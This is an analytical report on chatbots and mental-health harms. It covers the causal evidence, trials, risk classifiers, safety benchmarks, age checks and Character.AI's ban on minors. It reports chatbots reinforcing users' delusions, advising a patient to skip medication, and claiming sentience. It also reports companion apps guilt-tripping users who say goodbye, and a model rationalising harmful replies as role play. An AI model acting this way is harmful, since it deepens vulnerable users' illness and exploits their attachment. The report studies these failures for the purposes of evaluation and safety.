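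The case is strongest in limiting confounding, which occurs when something else explains both the chatbot use and the illness. The man had no drug use or earlier illness, which rules out the most obvious alternatives, but it does not rule out the pressure of a master's thesis, any sleep he lost or his age. Most of the other published cases have more competing explanations. *Playing with the dials of belief* lists isolation, insomnia, unstable mood and compulsive internet use as common in the patients' histories, along with stimulants and a type of Parkinson's medication that acts on dopamine.

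The same article suggests that stimulants may make a user more responsive to a chatbot's praise. If so, the drug and the chatbot could each make the other more harmful, and it would make little sense to single out one as the cause. Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* likewise describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors.

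A causal link is plausible. Østergaard argues in *Chatbots and delusions* that mania needs a different explanation from delusions. He proposes that a chatbot could boost an elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts, feed the heightened sexual interest that often comes with mania, or keep the person awake. Sleep loss is the best supported of these mechanisms, but video games and night shifts can also cause it.

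Newer models may be less dangerous. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5 replied better to psychotic prompts than the free version of ChatGPT, though it still often replied badly. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* adds that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to use the free version because they are more likely to be poor.

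*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. This is clearly right about causing it, but the standard may be too strict for worsening it, since a well-documented chain of events can be persuasive without a clinical trial. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old who already feared chemicals and might have stopped taking his tablets anyway, but it is hard to believe that his chatbot's advice to skip doses made no difference.

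The tests are harder to apply to suicide. Nobody can observe whether a person who has died would have recovered after they stopped using the chatbot. Many people with suicidal thoughts never act on them, so an investigator who finds weeks of such thoughts in a chat log still can't tell why this person did. The best evidence would come from comparing large groups, such as users of a chatbot before and after a safety change.

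### What randomised trials have found

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups are alike on average at the start. Trials of chatbots have so far measured common problems such as loneliness and depression.

Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People assigned personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

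This last finding got most of the attention, but it did not come from the randomised part of the trial, because participants chose how long to talk. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would otherwise be.

In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. These effects were short-term, and someone who feels better after each conversation could still see their friends less often over a year.

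The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025), who tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. They gave 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either four weeks with Therabot or a place on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The effect size was about 0.85 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 for anxiety and 0.63 for eating problems. Researchers usually call 0.8 large.

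A comparison with a waiting list tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people on the list get no attention and know it. The researchers also monitored Therabot's messages and excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, the people whose safety is in question. The trial was also far too small to detect a rare harm. If none of about 100 Therabot users becomes psychotic, the true risk could still be almost 3 per cent.

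Much of the older research is even less relevant to ChatGPT. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, distinguishes AI chatbots from rule-based ones, which follow a decision tree written in advance. A rule-based program can't spend three weeks elaborating a user's theory of numbers, so its safety record is weak evidence of how safe a model with that ability is.

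A chatbot could also slightly cheer up a million lonely people, make 50 of them seriously ill, and still appear beneficial in any trial of ordinary size.

### A study that could separate the claims

Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow people forward in time and include their chat logs. Such a study could recruit people with early signs of psychosis before any crisis, then track their sleep, drug use, symptoms and conversations week by week. If long nights with the chatbot regularly came before the first sleepless week and odd beliefs, the illness would be less likely to have caused the chatbot use. A breakup or a stressful exam could still have caused both the use and the symptoms.

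A randomised trial would deal with that problem. Researchers could run one ethically by giving half of a large group a safer chatbot than usual, such as one that disagrees more, remembers less and discourages late-night conversations. They would then follow everyone's health records for several years.

Each of the four claims predicts a different result. If the ordinary chatbot causes illness, more of its users will become psychotic and the gap between the groups will last. If it only triggers episodes, its users will fall ill sooner, but the other group will gradually catch up. If it worsens episodes, similar numbers will fall ill in both groups, but users of the ordinary chatbot will stay in hospital longer. If it shapes only the content of delusions, the groups will differ mainly in their themes.

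If 25 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic illness each year, a one-year trial comparing a safer chatbot with an ordinary one would need about 1.7 million people in each group to detect a 20 per cent difference. Only a large chatbot company could run that trial, and it would need users' consent to link their accounts to their medical records. A trial of high-risk patients could be smaller. If 10 per cent of them became psychotic within a year on the safer chatbot and 12 per cent on the ordinary one, about 3,800 in each group would be enough, though the trial would probably still need many clinics in several countries.

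Patients would also have to use only the chatbot they were given. Anyone who found the safer version cold or argumentative could open another chatbot on the same phone, and a person who was becoming manic or paranoid might be among the first to do so.

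## Detecting a user at risk

A company can respond to a crisis during a conversation only if something alerts it. The warning can come from the chatbot itself, a human reviewer, or a risk classifier, which is separate software that scores messages or whole conversations for signs of danger. Plain statements of suicidal intent are fairly easy to detect, while delusions are much harder. Because few users are in danger in any given week, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

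### Where a warning can come from

The chatbot can use the conversation so far to connect "I've found a new home for my dog" with a remark an hour earlier about being a burden. But a long conversation can mislead it. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning text that one model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, produced before its replies. The model often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role play. In a conversation about whether AI is sentient, its reasoning text described it as alive "within the narrative" through the user's love.

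A risk classifier runs separately from the chatbot, often on one message at a time. It scores each message and flags any that pass a set threshold. It can easily catch "I want to kill myself tonight" but will probably miss "I've sorted everything out, thank you for listening", which is alarming only after weeks of talk about suicide. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it, and possibly no one acted on the self-harm messages that OpenAI's systems found in Adam Raine's conversations.

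Software that scores whole conversations can combine several weak signs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context" that combines safety signals from different conversations. This could help detect risk in a user who mentions insomnia on Monday and asks about wills on Thursday. But it requires storing sensitive information about users, and one bad week could affect how the chatbot treats someone long afterwards.

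Human reviewers can recognise when software has flagged a film script or a private joke by mistake. OpenAI said in 2025 that a small team reviewed conversations in which its systems had detected a user planning to harm others. Reviewers like these see only the conversations that software flags, so they can't find the cases it misses.

### Why delusions are harder to detect

Delusions can be harder to detect than suicidal intent. People who intend to kill themselves sometimes say so in fairly predictable words, but a delusion can be about anything, and the person may sound delighted. Allan Brooks wrote to ChatGPT about number theory and encryption, and software would have had to work out that the mathematics was wrong to recognise his delusion from the text.

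A modern model might manage that, but users' claims to have made discoveries with a chatbot are also more plausible than they were in 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Claims about private life are even harder to check, because a woman with a real stalker and a woman with a paranoid delusion could send the same message.

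The strength of a belief also matters, but it is hard to judge from one message. Shimgekar and colleagues give examples from their software, which scores delusion-related language from 0 to 1. A post about the world feeling unreal and staged scores 0.94, although it came from a forum about depersonalisation, which is not a delusion. A post about hearing voices that comment on the writer's actions scores lower, at 0.88. The low-scoring examples are about subjects like ovens and heat transfer, which are easy to tell apart from delusions. Thriller plots, prayers and accounts of real harassment would be a much harder test.

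Companies can avoid some of this difficulty by checking the chatbot's replies instead of assessing the user's state of mind. Steven Adler did this when he tested one of Brooks's conversations, so he didn't have to decide first whether Brooks was deluded.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) takes a similar approach, with AI judges that answer yes-or-no questions about a reply. The questions include whether the reply validates a delusion or hallucination and whether it labels the user as psychotic or tries to diagnose them. But the judges' instructions state that the user shows signs of psychosis, which a company would not know in advance.

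### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15 per cent of them, or 1,500, are at risk, matching OpenAI's estimate for possible suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of them finds 1,425 and misses 75. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500 users, it produces 9,985 false alarms. Only about one in eight of the 11,410 flagged users is at risk.

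A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more people. The accuracy figures in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | At-risk users found | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
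| Strict: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,200 | 300 | 999 | 55% |
| Very strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 900 | 600 | 100 | 90% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one removes nine in ten false alarms, but the classifier then misses another 225 people at risk. The better threshold depends on what happens after the classifier flags someone. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do a lot of harm. A company could therefore use a loose threshold for the helpline and a very strict one for anything more intrusive.

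Human review of every flag would be expensive. With 800 million weekly users, the middle threshold would produce about 9.1 million flags a week. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. The strict threshold would require about 3,700.

A second check can reduce false flags. Suppose software that reads the whole conversation keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags from the middle threshold and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones. About 1,280 correct flags and 500 false ones would remain, so 72 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both checks may make the same mistakes, such as flagging a song lyric.

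OpenAI estimates that psychosis and mania are rarer than suicidal intent, at 0.07 per cent of weekly users. Even if a classifier detected them as accurately as it detects suicidal intent, which is unlikely, only about one flag in 16 would be correct at the middle threshold.

Small error rates per message can also add up over many messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 messages has about a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and someone who sends 11,000 has about a two in three chance. The 19 people whose chat logs Stanford researchers studied sent an average of about 11,000 messages each. A company that acts on any single flag will therefore act on false alarms for many of its heaviest users.

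### How far clinicians agree

To test a classifier or a chatbot, researchers need correct answers, which usually come from clinicians. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, with at least three ratings for each. The clinicians judged how severe each risk was, whether the chatbot had recognised it, and how well the chatbot had explored it.

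Two clinicians who read the same conversation agreed on the severity of suicide risk 65.7 per cent of the time and on self-harm 83.9 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent risk, a difference that could decide whether someone gets help tonight or an appointment next week. A classifier can be only roughly right about the severity of suicide risk if the experts who label its data disagree about a third of the time.

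The clinicians agreed 98.2 per cent of the time on whether chatbots had shown sound clinical judgement. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because nearly every chatbot did well on those questions, and two raters who always answered "yes" would agree perfectly. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The software that scores replies in *DelusionEval* agreed with human raters 78 per cent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.57.

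Vowels and colleagues also used GPT-4o as an automated judge. It matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 per cent of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o applied the scoring rules more consistently than individual clinicians. But the comparison favours GPT-4o, because a consensus of several people contains fewer errors than one person's ratings. A single clinician would therefore probably also agree with the consensus more often than with a colleague. On the severity of suicide risk, GPT-4o matched the consensus only 77.5 per cent of the time.

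### What newer models score

In October 2025 OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 before and after an update, on difficult prompts based on real conversations. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 out of 1 on mental health prompts, and from 0.874 to 0.933 on prompts about self-harm intent. The version before the update, from August, already handled self-harm fairly well but did badly on the other mental health prompts. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

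Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a much broader comparison in August 2026. It ran over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. AI judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

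*DelusionEval* uses chat logs from 18 of the 19 people in the earlier Stanford study. The researchers gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored the model's next reply. They tested the models on 589 of these stretches of conversation.

K-Bench covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, but not psychosis or mania. It compares 125 configurations of 33 models, each in conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated patients.

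| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce, August 2026: conversations that reinforced delusions or mania | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 | 69–82% |
| | Newest models | 2–36% |
| *DelusionEval*, August 2026: replies with delusional content, such as endorsing a delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| | GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| K-Bench, September 2026: recognising and exploring risk, out of 100 | Claude Fable 5, the highest | 96.1 |
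| | Lowest of 125 configurations | 52.4 |

The models' clearest remaining weakness on K-Bench is asking questions. They averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. When someone says they can't go on, a weak model may reply kindly without finding out whether they are in immediate danger. Transluce found that recent models also still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggest that the user is writing about their own.

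More reasoning before the reply doesn't reliably help. Vowels and colleagues compared 30 pairs of configurations that differed only in the amount of reasoning. More reasoning improved the risk score in nine pairs and lowered it in 21, although the average change was only about half a point.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were worse in some ways than earlier models at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions a company adds to the start of each conversation in its app.

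OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and reports significant gains on every set of tests. This is the right kind of test for cases that a message-by-message classifier misses, but OpenAI wrote both the tests and the safety policies behind them.

Google's *An update on our mental health work* says the company has trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to distinguish gently between subjective experience and objective fact. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for its approach to safety evaluation. Outside tests such as Transluce's are therefore especially useful for judging Gemini.

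### Single messages and long conversations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows that the length of a test can greatly affect its results. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3 per cent of single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm. It behaved appropriately throughout only 60 per cent of longer conversations on the same subjects, with a margin of error of 14 points. With the system prompt from Anthropic's app, the figures were 100 and 94 per cent.

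The drop is partly due to the scoring, since one bad reply fails a whole conversation. A model with a 97.5 per cent chance of giving a good reply each time would give 20 good replies in a row only about 60 per cent of the time. The longer tests are also harder because their simulated users try to steer the model gradually towards harm.

*DelusionEval* provides better evidence that length itself matters, because the researchers tested the same user messages with different amounts of earlier conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 messages of history raised the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often earlier replies showed the same behaviour, in case the model was copying them.

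The large effect of Anthropic's system prompt suggests that tests without one may make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is for ordinary users. Transluce, however, found that models in consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models accessed through the developer interface, apart from displaying banners with sources of help. Both findings can be true because Transluce compared several companies' models on many behaviours, while Anthropic's figures are for its own models on its own suicide and self-harm tests. Testing a particular app directly gives the best evidence of how safe it is.

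### Whether simulated users resemble patients

Researchers can't test chatbots on suicidal people, so most tests use a language model to play the patient. Vowels and colleagues checked whether their simulated patients were realistic by comparing them with real people in 50 voice conversations with a chatbot called Amanda. The wording overlapped substantially. But the studies behind the real conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison used only simulated patients who were not at risk. The comparison shows that a model can sound like an ordinary user, but it is weak evidence that a model can realistically simulate someone who is suicidal.

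*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checks VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and the researchers measured how often they identified the simulated user's intended level of risk. The researchers excluded one clinician from this analysis who had helped write the users' profiles and knew the intended levels. Even a perfect result would show only that clinicians could recognise the risk in simulated users, and the signs in real patients may be much less clear.

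Transluce used anonymised information about real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude to make its simulated users more realistic. This should make what they write and ask for more realistic, but it helps less with timing, because a simulated user has to reveal the problem within one conversation and a real person may take months.

Real chat logs avoid these problems but have others. The 18 people in *DelusionEval* had all reported harm, and their side of each conversation is fixed. If a newer model disagreed with a user early on, the next message in the log would still be the user's reply to GPT-4o's agreement. The researchers also replaced names with invented ones, sometimes with professional titles that look odd in a casual chat, which might have revealed to some models that they were in a test. Simulated users can react to better replies, so the two methods complement each other.

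### Other languages and dialects

All the conversations in K-Bench are in English. Anthropic tests single messages in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but combines the results into one published figure, which can hide a weaker result in one language. If each language had the same number of prompts, a score of 99.3 per cent could mean perfect results in six languages and harmful replies to one risky message in 20 in the seventh.

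Dialect could cause errors even within one language. A classifier trained on little teenage slang might flag a girl who writes "I'm dead" to mean she is laughing, and one trained on little regional speech might miss a local expression for wanting to die. Classifiers may also make more errors with people who switch between two languages or write Arabic in Latin letters. Even a small increase in false alarms matters. If the middle threshold wrongly flagged 2 per cent of a dialect's speakers instead of 1 per cent, only about one in 15 flags for that group would be correct.

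Delusions are also hard to detect because what counts as one depends on the person's culture. Hearing from an ancestor may be an ordinary religious experience in one family and a sign of illness in another. Companies need clinicians who know the culture to help write the tests and review the flags, because good translation won't solve this problem.

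## Estimating users' ages and restricting minors

Companies use age to decide who gets a more restricted chatbot because it is easier to establish than a user's state of mind. OpenAI uses ChatGPT users' behaviour to predict which of them are minors. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters.

### Four ways to judge a user's age

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Known error rate | An adult wrongly treated as a minor |
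|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared age | A date of birth the user types | An exact but unchecked age | None published, but lying is easy | Unlikely, unless the adult mistypes the date |
| Age prediction | Stated age, account history, topics, times and patterns of use | Probably under 18, or not | OpenAI reportedly classed about 12% of minors as adults; no figure for the opposite error | Gets the teen version until a selfie or ID check |
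| Face estimation | A live selfie | An estimated age | OpenAI gives none | May need to show an ID |
| Identity document | A photo of the ID, often with a selfie to match | A date of birth | OpenAI gives none | May stay restricted without a valid, readable ID |

Asking users their age mostly identifies minors who answer honestly. Before Character.AI's ban, Hwb, the Welsh Government's education website, warned that the service asked only for a date of birth and that users could easily enter a false one.

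Age prediction can catch some of these users, but the clues are often weak. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used a language model to identify Reddit posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as mentions of exams or parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95 per cent of the posts it identified as teenage were correct, but it missed 26 per cent of the teenage posts. The researchers did not verify the writers' ages, so these figures are approximate. A chatbot company should do better because it can use months of activity.

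Face estimation is most likely to misclassify people whose age is near the cut-off. If its estimates are typically off by two years, it can distinguish a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old but can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A company could require ID from anyone who looks under 21, but this would affect many young adults.

### OpenAI's age prediction

According to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*, a plan from September 2025, even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age, so ChatGPT would treat users whose age is in doubt as under 18. OpenAI launched the system on 20 January 2026 and kept that default (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). At first the system mainly restricted content, including graphic violence, romantic role play and depictions of self-harm.

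In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for anyone who gives their age as 13 to 17 or who the software predicts is under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the teen version should not use romantic language, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. This version also reminds users more often to take breaks.

The prediction can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT normally for months may get the teen version. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the account stays active and the user can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and stops running age prediction on the account once the user has verified their age.

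The Decoder reports that the system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. Sherwood News gives the same error rate, but both outlets rely on one *Wall Street Journal* report. That error rate also predates the teen version, so the system may have improved.

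The error rate mattered particularly because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

Treating users of uncertain age as minors doesn't prevent all these errors, because the software's estimate can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. A 16-year-old who gave a false birth date and mostly asks about spreadsheets may look like an adult.

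A more cautious system would catch more minors but also restrict more adults. Suppose 100 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are minors, and the software misses 12 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults as minors. The 5 per cent figure is hypothetical because OpenAI's help page gives no error rate. The teen version would then have 88 million minors and 35 million adults, so more than a quarter of its users would be adults.

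TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* confirms that ChatGPT has applied its teen restrictions to some adults and that some of them worry about the privacy of the checks, but it does not show how many.

Correctly identifying a minor also helps only if the teen version is safer. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, the US children's advocacy group where Fowler works. Some safeguards worked, but others, including alerts to parents, failed. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that most of the safeguards failed and that ChatGPT still talked to teenagers like a friend. Common Sense Media recommends that under-18s not use ChatGPT at all. Its testers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary teenagers encounter them.

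### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the ban began on 25 November. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that minors could still create images and reread old chats. Character.AI also promised other creative features, such as making stories and videos with the characters.

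SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the ban would affect about two million of Character.AI's 20 million users. The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It also faced several lawsuits from families, including one from Sewell Setzer's mother.

Character.AI at first tried to identify minors by the kinds of characters users chatted with. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) describes a plan to combine the company's own software with services such as Persona, and to use face recognition and government IDs only if those were not enough. This spares most users from showing a face or an ID. But the later checks apply only to people the first check flags, so they may miss a minor who initially passes as an adult.

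Some minors seem to have stayed on Character.AI despite its ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of the platform's young users, says that weak enforcement makes it easy to sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. It cites their large presence on TikTok, where they share characters and conversations. Old clips can keep circulating after their makers have lost access, so the TikTok activity is weak evidence of how many got past the ban.

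Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), on the company's blog, says the service will close if no suitable buyer comes forward. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. That explanation doesn't show how much the ban contributed.

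### Where the young users went

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found that some banned users moved to large uncensored services and others to small apps, many run by solo developers. Developers advertised in Reddit communities where teenagers were asking for alternatives. Dennis Colley, who launched the app HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were about 16 to 25 years old.

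Many of the companion services the Bureau reviewed asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. One developer told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away. Some services offered characters built around coercion or self-harm. The developer of another app, Seewa AI, could read every conversation, although the app told users that their chats were encrypted.

The investigation shows that some young people moved to less safe services, but not how many. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users, and OpenCharacter, another of the apps, had about 100,000 of all ages. Both numbers are small compared with the roughly two million minors the ban affected. Other minors may have stayed under a false age, switched to a general assistant such as ChatGPT or stopped using chatbots.

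### The case for barring minors from companion chatbots

Supporters of a ban argue that the danger lies in the relationship itself, so filtering individual messages can't remove it. The Bureau reports that Julian De Freitas, a Harvard researcher, analysed 1,200 exchanges in which users said goodbye on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4 per cent, the chatbot's reply used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In a follow-up study, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A teenager with school the next morning would find such replies hard to resist, and a filter for sexual or violent content would not catch them.

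Filters also fail to block the content they are meant to block. In one account that Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase, a user told a chatbot they were underage, but it continued with sexual role play. If companies can't make these products reliably safe for children, keeping children out is a reasonable alternative, as it is with other products that are safe only for adults.

The evidence of benefit is also thin. In its assessment of Character.AI, Common Sense Media says the service may help with loneliness, but that such claims rest on "shaky ground". De Freitas's experiments on loneliness found a benefit but measured only short-term effects.

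### The case against a ban

A ban on minors takes chatbots away from teenagers who rely on them. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) quotes one who "cried over it for days" after losing Character.AI. In Reddit posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user said an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction locked them out. Others wanted limits on sexual content but not on comfort or creative uses. These posts come from people who cared enough to write, and strong grief can be a sign of dependence as well as of real help. Still, suddenly cutting off an isolated teenager could cause a crisis, so any ban should come with notice and an offer of human support.

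Most teenagers who use these services are not admitted to a psychiatric ward. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), by researchers who studied young users, argues that Character.AI's ban also ended teenagers' playful and creative experiments.

A third objection concerns privacy, since a company can't reliably keep minors out without checking adults too. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI acknowledges that asking for IDs is a "privacy compromise for adults" but considers it worthwhile. One user in the Reddit study left a service rather than show their face because they feared hackers or being identified. People who talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or their sexuality have more reason than most to want anonymity.

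Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that promises about such data may not last. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the company planned to auction the chats of 2.1 million minors on 1 December 2026. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale. The records are conversations rather than selfies or IDs, and a company might have kept them without any age checks, but estimating age from behaviour gives it another reason to do so.

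The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, opposes both age checks for all users and bans for all minors. Writing for the foundation in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that these policies cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults without properly addressing the risks. But Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for effective rules, and wants measures aimed specifically at children's conversations about suicide.

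The proposed alternative is a "child flag" that parents could switch on when setting up a phone or computer. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it is on. Nobody would have to upload a photo of their face or an ID, and parents would need to set the flag only once per device. But it would protect only children whose parents switch it on, which might leave out a lonely teenager with inattentive parents. Ambrose also warns policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", which is hard to accept given how often chatbots in the Stanford logs endorsed users' delusions.

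If one company bans minors, teenagers may move to worse services, which is a strong objection to such a ban. The objection is weaker against a law that covers every service, although regulators would struggle to find hundreds of tiny apps. On balance, barring minors from open-ended companion chat is easier to defend than barring them from general assistants, because companion apps profit directly from attachment and their benefits are less certain.

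Such a ban would still miss many of the known cases, including those of Adam Raine and Mathias Habib, who both used ChatGPT.

### What age checks cannot do

When Character.AI announced its ban, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the company's age checks and the broader harms of chatbots. Four of the eight people in the cases compared earlier, including Allan Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg, were adults, so even a perfect age check would have allowed them to use the chatbots.

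A cut-off of 18 is also awkward for psychosis, because a ChatGPT user with a verified date of birth leaves the teen version at that age, just as the risk of a first episode is becoming significant.

Age checks do not assess a person's health. A 30-year-old man who has barely slept for a week can prove with a selfie that he is an adult and regain access to the less restricted version of ChatGPT. OpenAI uses the times of day when someone is on ChatGPT to help estimate their age, though the same information might also reveal that they have stopped sleeping.

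Some of the teen restrictions could also help adults. The chatbots in the Stanford logs often implied that they were sentient. A rule against such claims would make sense for users of any age, and a company could apply it to everyone without asking for ID.

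## What happens after a risk is detected

When a chatbot or its monitoring software detects that a user may be in danger, the company can escalate, meaning it can go beyond the chatbot's ordinary reply. The early steps happen inside the conversation within seconds. Later steps involve other people, so they take longer and do more harm if the software was wrong.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | How it can fail |
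|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | Any sign of distress | The chatbot | Seconds | It comforts the user without asking about suicide |
| Helpline details | Talk of suicide or self-harm | The chatbot or a risk classifier | Seconds | They never appear, or the user ignores them |
| More cautious model | Signs of acute distress | Software | Seconds | The change of tone feels like a rejection |
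| Break or end of conversation | Long use, a set time of day or a broken rule | Software, a parent or staff | Seconds for a reminder, longer for a ban | It leaves someone alone in a crisis |
| Human review | Software flags a serious concern | Trained staff | OpenAI aims for under an hour | Staff are too slow or misread the conversation |
| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | Reviewers agree that the concern is serious | Trained staff | After the review | Nobody is linked to the account, or the contact is asleep |
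| Emergency services | Immediate danger to life | Staff | Depends on finding the person | Police go to the wrong address or make things worse |

### Steps inside the conversation

A good first reply acknowledges the person's distress and asks whether they are thinking about suicide. Chatbots often skip the question, as the K-Bench results showed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media in October 2026, reports that the teen version missed more than one in four crisis referrals. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, told Chatterjee that the chatbot's answers in a crisis had generally become shorter and better in substance.

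When a user talks about suicide, ChatGPT can show a panel with the number of a local crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. Character.AI announced a similar pop-up in October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued the company, and Anthropic added a banner to Claude's app in 2025. These panels help only if the person contacts someone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes ChatGPT's panel but doesn't say how many people use it. OpenAI could count taps on the number without reading anyone's conversation, though a tap wouldn't show whether the call helped.

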